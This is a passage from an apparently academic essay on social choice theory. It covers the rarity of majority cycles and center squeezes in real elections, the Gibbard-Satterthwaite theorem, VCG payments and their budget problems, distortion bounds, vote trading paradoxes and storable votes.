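A reader could object that Quinn made up the utilities in these calculations. Anyone can make a candidate look good by choosing suitable numbers, and even the rule that a favourite is worth 9 to nearly everyone assumes a way to compare different people's utilities.

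But several conclusions depend only on the rankings, so they hold however much people care. The dark horse is still worse than A or B for 97 voters, and in the lesser-evil example 60 voters could still elect B by voting for their favourite. Gore is still the Condorcet winner, and A's and B's supporters are still better off cooperating than letting C win. Promises about voting could therefore help in all four examples even if nobody could measure how strongly voters feel.

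Conclusions about total value are less certain because they depend on how much each voter values the candidates. If each of the dark horse's three supporters valued D at more than 164, D would have the highest total, and those three could afford to compensate everyone else. In the chicken dilemma, C's supporters can profit from buying votes and lowering the total only if C is worth between about 2.2 and 12.9 to each of them. Below that range they cannot afford the votes, and above it C has the highest total.

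The conclusion about the center squeeze is the most sensitive to the value assigned to a compromise, and it changes when that value rises above about 3.5 out of 9. Unlike Quinn, McCune and Wilson simulate 4,001 voters and three candidates on a line or a plane, and a voter's utility from a candidate falls with the distance between them. A candidate halfway between two extremes is half as far from each extreme as they are from each other, so compromises do better than in Quinn's example.

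When most voters were near the middle of a line and everyone ranked all the candidates, instant runoff elected the candidate with the lowest total utility in 0.19 per cent of 100,000 simulated elections. The highest rate in the main comparison was 21.2 per cent, for an electorate with opposing camps on two separate dimensions, in which each voter had a 35 per cent chance of naming only one candidate. Condorcet methods generally did slightly better than instant runoff, and plurality did much worse.

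### How often cycles and center squeezes occur

Majority cycles are very rare in public elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić 2026) examined ranked ballots from the United States, Scotland and Australia. Two of the 538 American elections, 14 of the 1,070 Scottish ones and none of the 328 Australian ones lacked a Condorcet winner, or about 0.8 per cent altogether. Most of the Scottish elections filled several council seats at once. Foley and Maskin mention a mayoral race in New South Wales as another exception, but Todd and Volić, using data from the same source, found a Condorcet winner in every Australian election.

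Both American cycles were in local races. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The cycle would have ended if eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead. The other cycle was in a 2022 Oakland school board election, with margins of 299, 557 and 46.

Ranked ballots are scarce in national elections, so Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. People in these surveys had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They argue that cycles are rare because people's preferences largely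 follow ideology. A cycle requires each of three candidates to be the last choice of a sizeable group, and candidates in the middle are seldom anyone's last choice.

Small groups choosing among many options have a Condorcet winner less often. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 74 per cent had one. Those that did averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Ties probably explain some of the polls without a winner. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a Condorcet winner in 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300. Quinn's estimate that cycles arise 1 to 5 per cent of the time is therefore somewhat high for public elections and probably too low for committees choosing from a long list.

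Center squeezes are also uncommon. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) covers 419 American elections with a Condorcet winner and reports that instant runoff failed to elect that candidate in 1.1 per cent of them. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that most such flaws are rare. The main exception is winners who lack a majority of all the ballots because some voters ranked none of the finalists. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 elections and finds that instant runoff and Condorcet methods agree in the overwhelming majority of cases.

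The best-known examples are the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and the 2022 election in Alaska. In Burlington, the Democrat Andy Montroll would have beaten every rival head to head but lost to the Progressive Bob Kiss. In Alaska, Begich was the Condorcet winner, but he had the fewest first choices and Peltola won. Foley and Maskin calculate that Begich would have won if 3 per cent of the electorate, drawn from Palin supporters who ranked him second, had ranked him first. McCune and Wilson add two elections from 2021, a mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a city council election in Moab, Utah.

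These rates are low partly because many elections are not close. If a candidate has a majority of first choices, that candidate is also the Condorcet winner, and no squeeze is possible. A more serious problem, which Foley and Maskin raise, is that centrists who expect to lose may not run. They suggest that Rob Portman, a moderate Republican senator from Ohio who retired in 2022, could have beaten either party's nominee head to head but would have finished third under plurality or instant runoff. They guessed at the voters' rankings, so the example shows how a squeeze could be missing from election results, but not how often this happens.

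The rules that countries use for national elections fail to elect the Condorcet winner more often. In Barbaro and Kurella's 41 presidential elections, the Condorcet winner took office about 78 per cent of the time. In an extreme case, Mexico's 2000 election, Vicente Fox won with the most votes although he would have lost to each of his rivals head to head. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas would have beaten every other candidate head to head but came third.

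None of these figures measures how often a mild majority overrides an intense minority. Ranked ballots do not record intensity, and the surveys' 11-point scale sets the same maximum score for someone who slightly prefers a party and someone who would give up a month's pay to see it win. Election data therefore provide the least evidence about the failure most closely tied to the lack of payments.

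| Failure | Main cause | Would an agreement on how to vote help? | Would a different ballot help? | What would payments do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark horse | Ballot design | Yes | Yes | Nothing that a promise could not do |
| Lesser evil | Missing coordination | Yes | Yes | Compensate the few who lose |
| Center squeeze | Ballot design, if the Condorcet winner should win | Yes | Yes | Favour Bush, with Quinn's numbers |
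| Chicken dilemma | Missing coordination | Yes | Yes, but a full cure allows center squeezes | Settle who gives way, or let C's supporters buy victory |
| Majority cycle | None of these | No | No | Rank the options without making a majority agreement stable |
| Mild majority against intense minority | Missing compensation | No | Only if voters report intensity honestly | Make a change that benefits everyone possible |

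## Payments as a way to get honest votes

A ballot that records intensity can protect an intense minority only if people fill it in honestly. When Ann, Alex and Bob added up their reported values, Ann could get proposal A passed by exaggerating. Payments can remove the reason to exaggerate, because the group can charge people for the effect their reports have on the result.

### What a voting rule cannot do

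People can also gain by lying when they report only rankings. If Lily, Pete and Chris vote first between the library and the park, sincere voting ends with the car park, Lily's last choice. If she votes for the park in the first round, it beats the library and then the car park, so she gets her second choice.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is almost unavoidable. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement of their theorem. If a rule uses ranked ballots to choose one winner and leaves nothing to chance, at least one of these things is true:

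- Someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.
- One person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
- At most two outcomes are possible, however people vote.

The theorem allows voters to have any preferences. It shows that a voter can sometimes gain by lying, but not how often. One example of the third possibility is a majority vote between the library and the park, with the car park left out. Nobody has a reason to lie under that rule, but the car park can't win even if all three members want it.

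Other kinds of ballot do not help. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that any deterministic procedure with three or more possible outcomes is either a dictatorship or can leave some voter without a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In the chicken dilemma, for example, a supporter of A should approve both A and B if C might win, but only A if the contest is between A and B.

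Bob loses in an honest vote, and Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that such a vote ignores how much people care. The committee's problem is different, because Lily would have a reason to misreport her ranking even if all three members cared equally.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

A group can get around the theorem by drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice. With n voters, someone who names the park instead of the library raises the park's chance of winning by 1/n, lowers the library's by the same amount, and changes nothing else. Everyone therefore does best to name their true favourite.

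Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, shows that a draw that gets honest votes can leave every voter worse off than another available outcome would. Suppose one voter values three candidates at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. The draw gives the first and third candidates an even chance, which is worth 0.5 to each voter. Both would prefer the second candidate for certain.

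Gibbard describes another honest method, which draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. He proved that every honest method based on rankings is a random mixture of two kinds of procedure: those in which only one person's ballot counts, and those in which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the method must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, the method must be a lottery that picks one voter and chooses that voter's top option.

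Zeckhauser's theorem also covers ballots that record intensity. According to Gibbard, it shows that no voting system can guarantee a lottery that is both Pareto-efficient and nondictatorial in a special sense. With two voters, Zeckhauser calls an outcome dictatorial if it is one voter's first choice and the other's last.

### Charging for a change in the result

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, uses money instead of chance. It takes its name from the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, and it works as follows:

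1. Each person reports what every option is worth to them in money.
2. The group chooses the option with the highest reported total.
3. For each person, the group works out which option would have won without that person's report.
4. The person pays the amount by which the others, according to their own reports, would have preferred that option.

Ann, Alex and Bob report 12, 10 and −30 for A. The total is −8, so the status quo, B, stays in place. Without Bob's report, A would have passed and given Ann and Alex 22 between them, so Bob pays 22. Without Ann's report the total would have been −20, and without Alex's it would have been −18. B would have won in both cases, so Ann and Alex neither pay nor receive anything.

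If Ann claims that A is worth 25 to her, the total becomes +5 and A passes. But her report has changed the result and left the other two worse off by 20 in total, since Bob loses 30 and Alex gains 10, so she has to pay 20 for something worth 12 to her.

Bob cannot gain by lying either. If he reports −60, he still pays 22. If he reports −20, A passes and he loses 30. His report affects whether he pays, but the amount depends only on Ann's and Alex's reports.

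Endriss (2009), in *Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof that honesty is always best. If the group chooses x, person i ends up with

vᵢ(x) + (the others' reported total for x) − H

where H is the highest total the others could have had without i. Person i cannot affect H, so i wants the group to choose whichever option maximises the first two terms together. The group always maximises the reported total, so an honest report from i makes it do exactly that. This is true even if everyone else is lying.

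VCG also works with more than two options. With the committee's earlier values, the totals were 13 for the library, 16 for the park and 12 for the car park, so VCG chooses the park. Pete and Chris alone would have chosen the car park, which is worth 12 to them compared with 10 for the park, so Lily pays 2. Lily and Chris alone would have chosen the library, which is worth 13 to them compared with 6 for the park, so Pete pays 7. Chris pays nothing, because Lily and Pete would have chosen the park anyway.

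The committee now has a method with no dictator in which no member gains by lying, even though majority votes form a cycle. This is consistent with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which allows people to have any preferences over outcomes. Here an outcome includes what each person pays, and VCG restricts preferences over these outcomes by assuming that everyone's utility is quasi-linear.

### Where the 22 goes

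VCG chooses the option with the highest total value, but the result is not a Pareto improvement on the majority vote:

| Result | Ann | Alex | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes by majority vote | 12 | 10 | −30 | −8 |
| B stays, Bob pays 22 to an outsider | 0 | 0 | −22 | −22 |
| B stays, Bob pays 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex | 12 | 10 | −22 | 0 |

Ann and Alex would have preferred the vote. If the money leaves the group, the three are worse off in total than they were with the wrong decision, so VCG looks efficient only if the calculation includes whoever receives the 22 in payments.

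The last row would solve this problem, since Bob would gain 8 and nobody would lose. But if Ann gets back whatever she says A is worth, she will say more than 12. She could report 19. The total would then be −1, so B would still be chosen, and she would collect 19.

An equal refund has the same flaw. If all three report honestly, each gets a third of Bob's payment of 22, or about 7.33. If Ann reports 19, Bob pays 29 and her share rises to about 9.67. To keep her honest, the group must base her refund only on what Alex and Bob report.

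Green and Laffont's 1977 theorem rules out refunds that always bring total payments to zero. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* summarises their two results, which apply when people's possible values are varied enough. First, any method that gives people no reason to misreport their values and always chooses the option with the highest total value must use VCG payments, in which each person pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus the others' total reported value for the chosen option. Second, no VCG payments add up to zero in every case.

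The example of two neighbours deciding whether to build a shared gate shows where the conflict comes from. The gate is worth either 4 or −5 to each of them, so they should build it only if both report 4. If they build it, Green and Laffont's first result requires each neighbour to receive a payment equal to the other's reported value of 4, plus an adjustment that depends only on the other's report. If they don't build it, each receives only the adjustment.

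There are four possible adjustments, because each neighbour has one for a report of 4 and one for a report of −5. Suppose the payments balance in every case:

- If one neighbour reports 4 and the other −5, the two adjustments in use must add up to zero. This can happen in two ways, and together they use all four adjustments, so the four add up to zero.
- If both report 4, their two adjustments plus 8 must add up to zero. If both report −5, the other two adjustments must add up to zero. So the four add up to −8.

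The neighbours must accept a surplus or deficit in some cases, make some wrong decisions, or give somebody a reason to lie.

Osborne and Rubinstein mention other drawbacks. People may object to paying when nothing gets built, as Bob does. It also takes time or experience to see that honesty is the best strategy. (Quadratic voting, in which people buy votes at a rising cost, has a simpler price list.)

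In their last example, two rich people value a project at 100 each, and 99 poor people value it at −1 each, although it would seriously harm them. The total is 101, so the project goes ahead. The rich pay nothing, because either one's 100 would have been enough to outweigh the poor people's total of −99.

Allies can exploit the same feature. If Ann and Alex each claim that A is worth 31, it passes and neither of them pays, because either report alone outweighs Bob's −30. So two people who trust each other can do better by lying together, even though honesty is the best strategy for anyone acting alone. Ann needs that trust because if Alex reports his true value of 10, A still passes but she has to pay 20.

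### When a pound is not always worth the same

VCG relies on each person having a fixed willingness to pay for one option over another. Suppose Rosa and Sam want to share an office at the harbour, the station or the market:

| | Harbour | Station | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Rosa | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Value to Sam | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Total value | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Price for Rosa | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Price for Sam | 0 | 4 | 10 |

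The last two rows show what Rosa and Sam would each pay under VCG if they chose that office. Rosa would pay 4 for the station, for example, because Sam would get 5 there instead of 9 at the market. After paying, Rosa would be left with 1 at the harbour, 2 at the station and 0 at the market. Sam would be left with 0, 1 and −1, so they both want the station.

Suppose the station office would leave Rosa short of cash, so that each pound she pays for it hurts twice as much. Paying 4 for the station now leaves her with 6 − 8 = −2, and she prefers the harbour. Sam's prices stay the same because they depend on how much Rosa would pay for her favourite, the harbour, rather than have another office for free. He still wants the station, so the prices no longer lead them to the same choice.

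Ma, Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, show that this problem is general. They assume only that people are worse off the more they pay and that their utility has no sudden jumps. With two people and at least three options, they prove that dictatorship is the only honest method that avoids chance, never pays the participants, and chooses an option free of charge when both like it best. They believe the same holds for larger groups but do not prove it.

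They also identify the parallel domain, the largest set of preferences for which a method can have VCG's good properties, including equal treatment of people and options. In this domain, the extra amount that Rosa would pay for the harbour over the station must not depend on how much she is already paying. Her utility may be any increasing function of value minus payment, so the last pound she pays can hurt more than the first. The condition is relaxed only for payments so high that she would rather have her least favourite office for free.

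This is only slightly more general than quasi-linear utility. Over the payments that matter, people must still rank packages of options and money as if their utility were quasi-linear, even if the utility numbers they assign to those packages are different.

The restriction disappears when there are only two options. Carla and Dan can use such a method to decide on their market hall, even though an extra pound is worth more to her if they build it. If she has £750 of their £1,000, she would pay up to £250 for the hall and Dan would pay up to £200 to prevent it, so they build it and she pays £200. If she has £300, they don't build it and Dan pays £100. In both cases, each of them has a reason to be honest.

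### The median rule

Voting can be honest without payments if people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite. Zeckhauser notes that such preferences, which made the vote on a tax rate stable, also remove any reason to misreport.

Suppose five residents must decide how many hours a day to open a swimming pool, and their favourites are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The median rule chooses the middle number, 5. The resident who wants 8 hours cannot raise the median by asking for 20, and asking for fewer than 5 would lower it. If the residents used the average instead, the result would be 5.4, and the same resident could raise it to 8 by asking for 21.

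The median rule does not contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because it relies on ruling out some preferences. A resident who wanted the pool open either all day or not at all could have a reason to lie. As with stability, the median rule has no simple equivalent for decisions with two or more dimensions.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly residents feel. Suppose each hour away from a resident's favourite costs 10 for each of the two residents who want 8 and 9 hours, and 1 for each of the other three. The total cost is 75 if the pool opens for 5 hours and 24 if it opens for 8. A group with many decisions to make can let its members save votes for the ones they care about most, but members can't do this in a single median vote.

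### How much rankings can miss

Distortion measures how much total value a group can lose because its voting rule uses only rankings. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the worst-case ratio of the highest total value of any option to the total value of the option the rule chooses. If the rule uses chance, the ratio uses the expected total value of its choice. A rule that always chose the best option would have a distortion of 1. The calculation assumes that people rank the options honestly, so it isolates the effect of missing information.

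The distortion has no limit if one voter can care a million times as much as another. Researchers therefore often assume that each voter's values are at least 0 and add up to 1. Suppose 51 voters value A and B at ½ each but rank A first, and 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. The majority chooses A, whose total value is 25.5, although B's is 74.5, nearly three times as high.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that, with m options, the lowest possible worst-case distortion grows in proportion to m² for rules that don't use chance and to √m for rules that do. With 100 options, ignoring constant factors, those values are 10,000 and 10.

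Requiring honest votes adds little to this loss if the group accepts a lottery. Zeckhauser suggests giving each option several tickets for every first place, fewer for every second place and so on, and then drawing a ticket. Ebadian and colleagues note that lotteries of this kind give voters no reason to misreport their rankings, and that the best of them has a distortion of about √(m log m), only slightly worse than √m. They also calculate that with a handful of options such lotteries do much better than the general formulas imply.

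More detailed ballots can reduce the loss further. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) considers voters who report which options they value above each of t thresholds. If the group chooses one winner and can use chance, the lowest possible distortion grows in proportion to m^(1/(t+1)). With 64 options, this is 8 for one threshold, 4 for two and 2 for five, again ignoring constant factors. But this result requires voters to report honestly, and a ballot with thresholds may give them a new reason to misreport.

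### Voters and candidates on a map

Another approach treats voters and candidates as points on a map and measures how bad a candidate is for a voter by the distance between them. Distortion is then the voters' total distance to the winner divided by their total distance to the best candidate.

Two voters disagree about candidates A and B. The first voter is halfway between the candidates, 1 mile from each, and slightly prefers A. The second is in the same place as B, 2 miles from A. The total distance is 3 miles for A and 1 mile for B, so choosing A gives a distortion of 3. A rule that chose B would do equally badly if the first voter were at A and the second were halfway, and the rankings are the same in both cases. A coin toss gives an expected total distance of 2 miles and a distortion of 2.

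Distortion is limited here because a voter who is nearly indifferent between two candidates must be at least about half as far from each candidate as the candidates are from each other. A mild majority can still outvote an intense minority, but the majority's members would be some way from the winner whichever candidate won.

No deterministic voting rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, and some achieve exactly 3. One of them, Plurality Veto, gives each candidate one point for each voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have any, and the last candidate with points wins. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, note that a Condorcet winner, when there is one, also has a distortion of at most 3.

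Cai and colleagues prove that a voting rule that uses chance can guarantee a distortion of at most 2.1248, close to the limit of 2.1126 that earlier work had shown no rule can beat. The main ideas in their analysis came from AI models. Drawing a ballot at random gives voters no reason to lie, but it guarantees only 3 − 2/n with n voters, which is barely below 3 in a large election.

The 2.1248 lottery may give many candidates some chance of winning, which can make it hard to explain or audit. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove that a lottery between two well-chosen candidates can always achieve distortion below 3. The improvement guaranteed for every election is extremely small, but the bound falls to 7/3 if some candidate is the first choice of half the voters. No lottery between two candidates can guarantee distortion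 below 7/3 in general.

A bargain can be worthwhile even when distortion is low. For example, A and B might be 30 miles apart on a straight road, with Bob at B, Ann 9 miles from A and Alex 10 miles from A. Ann is 12 miles closer to A than to B, Alex is 10 miles closer to A, and Bob is 30 miles closer to B, which matches their original values. The total distance is 49 miles for A and 41 for B, so the ratio for the majority's choice, A, is only about 1.2. But the difference is still 8, the same surplus that the three could share if Bob could pay the others.

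## Deals without money: trading votes and budgeting votes

If Bob cannot pay Ann, he may be able to trade her his vote on something else. Suppose she, Alex and Bob must also decide whether to build a playground, which is worth 20 to Ann, −5 to Alex and −4 to Bob. If they vote on each question separately, proposal A passes by 2 to 1 and the playground fails by 2 to 1. But Bob could offer to vote for the playground if Ann votes against A.

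| Result | Ann | Alex | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes, playground fails | 12 | 10 | −30 | −8 |
| A fails, playground passes | 20 | −5 | −4 | 11 |

Political scientists call this exchange vote trading, or logrolling. It requires no common unit of payment, because Ann and Bob each only have to prefer the second row to the first. So they can trade even if utility is nontransferable.

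Alex has no part in the deal and loses 15. The total happens to rise, but Ann and Bob would have made the same trade even if Alex had stood to lose 100.

### The hope that trading would end cycles

Buchanan and Tullock put vote trading at the centre of their account of majority rule. Casella and Macé find two definite claims in Tullock's writings: that vote trading will reach the Condorcet winner if there is one, and that it will prevent majority cycles if there is none. Tullock wrote that where logrolling is the norm, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes".

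When a group votes on several proposals, each alternative is a list of which proposals pass and which fail. Two proposals give four alternatives, and six give 64.

In 1967, R. E. Park showed that the only combination that can be the Condorcet winner is the one in which each proposal goes the way the majority wants, which is what the group gets without trading. In any other combination, at least one proposal goes against its majority, and that majority would gain from reversing the decision and leaving the rest alone. So trading cannot lead a group to a Condorcet winner that it would not have reached without trading.

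Park's argument assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that how much someone values a proposal doesn't depend on which other proposals pass. It would not apply to people who want a bridge only if they also get a road to it.

### Three trades that leave everyone worse off

The best-known objection to Buchanan and Tullock's optimism comes from Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. In their example, three people vote on six proposals. With names for the voters and numbers for the proposals, the values are:

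| Proposal | Ruth | Saul | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| All six | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every proposal has two supporters, so all six pass and each person gets 2. But Saul would gladly give up proposal 1, which is worth 2 to him, to stop proposal 2, which costs him 4. Mary is in the opposite position. She gives Saul her vote on proposal 2 in return for his on proposal 1, and both proposals fail. Each of the other pairs then finds a similar trade:

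| Stage | Still passing | Ruth | Saul | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 1 to 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saul and Mary trade on 1 and 2 | 3 to 6 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ruth and Saul trade on 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Ruth and Mary trade on 5 and 6 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade makes each trader 2 better off and the person left out 6 worse off. Everyone trades twice and is left out once, so everyone ends up 2 worse off.

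Ruth cannot protect herself by refusing to trade. Saul and Mary could follow their first trade with another on proposals 3 and 6, which would leave them with 5 each and Ruth with −8.

Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society, but that systematic trading by everybody causes trouble. Their own example gives little support to the first claim, because even one trade lowers the total from 6 to 4. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found a similar paradox when decisions require unanimity rather than a majority.

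Riker and Brams also noticed that both traders gain immediately only if each gives up a pivotal vote, one whose change would change the result. Otherwise the trade changes the result on at most one proposal, and at least one trader gains nothing. After Saul and Mary's two trades, Ruth still has a vote on all six proposals, but she has nothing to trade because none of her votes is pivotal.

### Where trading stops

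One trade often creates an opportunity for another, so it is not obvious that trading ever ends. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) models people exchanging votes as if the votes were paper ballots. Coalitions of any size may form, and they trade whenever the trade would make every member better off if voting took place immediately afterwards. An allocation of votes is stable if no coalition has such a trade.

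Trading tends to stop because people collect votes on the issues they care about most. In each of the trades in the table above, a person gives up a vote on a proposal worth 2 and gets one on a proposal worth 4. Casella and Palfrey calculate a score for each person by multiplying the number of votes the person holds on each proposal by the strength of their preference on it, then adding up the results. When two people trade one pivotal vote for another, both scores rise. The number of votes is limited, so the scores cannot rise forever.

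Vote trades in larger coalitions can lead back to the outcome they started from. Suppose four members of a seven-person council each sponsor a proposal worth 2 to its sponsor and −1 to each of the other three sponsors, while the remaining three members support all four proposals. Every proposal passes by 4 to 3, and each sponsor gets 2 − 3 = −1. The four sponsors can exchange votes so that every proposal fails and they all get 0. Two of them can then trade back their votes to pass their own proposals, which gives them 1 each and the other two −2. When the other two do the same, all four are back at −1.

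Casella and Palfrey prove that trading can always escape such circles, because from any starting point some sequence of trades ends at a stable allocation. If every available trade has some chance of happening next, trading is certain to reach a stable allocation eventually. If only pairs can trade, and they exchange no more votes than they need, every sequence of trades ends.

When coalitions are unrestricted, a stable result is also Pareto-efficient, because otherwise everyone could join a trade that benefited them all. Ruth, Saul and Mary would not stay at 0, since together they could reverse their trades and get 2 each. But stability and efficiency are weak requirements. The outcome that gives Ruth −8 meets both, as does any allocation in which one person holds a majority of the votes on every proposal, since that person always gets their favourite combination and nobody else can change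 it.

Trading can also lead a group away from a Condorcet winner. Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and three proposals, here called P, Q and R:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of P | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Value of Q | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Value of R | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| No trades: all pass | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
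| Voters 2 and 3 trade: only R passes | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Voters 4 and 5 trade: all pass | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade: only P passes | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Passing all three proposals is the Condorcet winner. Voters 2, 4 and 5 prefer it to the final result, and before the trading they could have outvoted the others. They cannot restore it now because voter 3 has collected three of the five votes on Q.

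The example also bears on an old dispute about whether vote trading and majority cycles arise under the same conditions. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, argued that they do, while John Ferejohn saw no logical connection. With three voters, any two who trade form a majority that prefers another combination, so a profitable trade means there is no Condorcet winner. With five voters, the two who trade may be in the minority. Casella and Palfrey find that trading always respects a Condorcet winner when there are only three voters or only two proposals, but not in general.

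Tullock's claim about cycles is right in one sense. After Ann and Bob's trade, only the playground passes, and no further trade would benefit everyone involved. But Alex and Bob, who form a majority, would prefer both proposals to fail. They can't bring this about because Bob has given away his vote on the playground. Trading has stopped the cycle by taking power away from a majority, without changing what that majority prefers.

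### Looking ahead, and what students did

People in this model don't consider what others will do next. Casella and Palfrey also tried a version in which people judge each trade by the final result of the whole sequence. Casella and Macé report that this version does worse, even though Saul and Mary might not start trading if they could see where it would end. With foresight, there may be no sequence of trades that ends at a stable allocation. Once anyone trades, the group also cannot end up with the Condorcet winner, because that is the outcome with no trades and nobody with foresight would start a series of trades that led back to it. Other definitions of foresight might give different results.

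Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the theory on 85 university students in groups of five, in an experiment also called *Trading Votes for Votes*. Each student could see everyone's values and votes on a screen and had two or three minutes to trade, with extra time after each deal. Students could offer a vote on one proposal for a vote on another, and could turn down a partner after seeing how the trade would change the results.

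When trading ended, the allocation was stable in 76 per cent of rounds with two proposals and 64 per cent of rounds with three, or just over two thirds overall. Simulated groups that traded at random ended farther from stability. For each role and proposal, the theory also predicted whether a student would finish with more or fewer votes than at the start. In all 29 cases where it predicted a change, the average number of votes students held changed in the predicted direction.

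The individual trades fit the theory less well. Only 17 to 26 per cent of them immediately benefited both traders, and more than 40 per cent changed nobody's payoff. Students often collected extra votes on proposals they cared about even when the votes made no difference, perhaps as insurance against later trades. Full foresight explained even fewer trades, because fewer than 10 per cent left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they made the deal.

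The Condorcet winner was the most common outcome in all three versions of the experiment, including one where the theory predicted a different result. This is weak support for Tullock, because students also got the Condorcet winner if their trades changed nothing.

### Trading in the dark

Members of real committees often don't know each other's preferences, so they can't tell which votes are pivotal. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* models two voters who may exchange votes on two issues. Each knows how likely various preferences are in the group, but not what the other prefers.

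An acquired vote changes the outcome only if the trading partner would have cast it the other way and the rest of the group is closely divided. With 11 voters, each as likely to favour an issue as to oppose it, the chance of this is about one in eight. The vote given up has the same chance of changing the outcome. In this symmetric case the two chances cancel out, so it is an equilibrium for each person to offer a vote on the issue they care less about for one on the issue they care more about.

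Such trades usually lower the group's total value. Suppose, for example, that how much each person cares about an issue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trade that changes the result reverses a 6 to 5 majority. On average, the person who acquired the vote gains 2/3 and the person who gave it up loses 1/3. Of the other nine, four gain and five lose, by an average of 1/2 each. The total therefore changes by 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 on average.

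The total rises only if the difference between how much the buyer and the seller care is greater than how much the average voter cares. This can happen in a group where a few people feel strongly and most are nearly indifferent, and in some cases in the model trading is very valuable. Majority rule produces its worst results in such groups, so they also have the most to gain from trading.

### Packages

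Legislators can put several proposals into one bill instead of exchanging votes. Suppose each of three members wants a different project, worth 5 to that member and −2 to each of the other two. Each project fails on its own by 2 to 1, but a bill with all three gives each member 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 and passes unanimously.

Members who vote together year after year may not need to combine their projects in a single bill. In a model by Carrubba and Volden that Casella and Macé describe, members support one another's projects because anyone who refuses will lose support later. Experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy found only partial cooperation of this kind. Earlier proposals passed more often than later ones, so whoever set the order could gain by putting their own favourites first.

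Control over packages can do more harm than that. Câmara and Eguia (2017) consider an agenda setter who wants to pass projects that the voters would reject. In Casella and Macé's version of the example, each project is worth 3 to one member and −2 to each of the others. All three projects together would cost everyone 1, so a single bill would fail unanimously. But the agenda setter can cut each project in half and offer three bills:

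| Bill | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of projects 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Half of projects 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Half of projects 2 and 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every bill passes by 2 to 1, but every member ends up worse off than if all the projects had failed. As with Ruth, Saul and Mary, each decision benefits two people at the expense of a third, and each person is the third at some point.

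The agenda setter needs to know the members' preferences and must be able to divide projects freely. A rule requiring a final vote on the whole set of bills would defeat this particular scheme. Câmara and Eguia show more generally that, under mild conditions, an agenda designed to pass as much as possible never leaves a majority better off than if nothing had passed.

### Saving votes for what matters

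Much of the harm in these examples falls on people outside the bargain. A group can avoid bargains by letting people move their own votes from one decision to another. Casella (2005) developed this idea, called storable votes, using the European Central Bank as an example of a committee that makes a series of decisions. In the simplest version, a person who faces ten decisions has ten votes and may cast several on one decision and none on others.

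Suppose Ann, Alex and Bob each have two votes to divide between proposal A and the playground, and each puts both on the issue that matters most to them. The playground passes with Ann's two votes, while proposal A ties, with Alex's two votes for it and Bob's two against. If a coin toss breaks the tie, Bob has an even chance of stopping A, which was certain to pass under ordinary majority rule.

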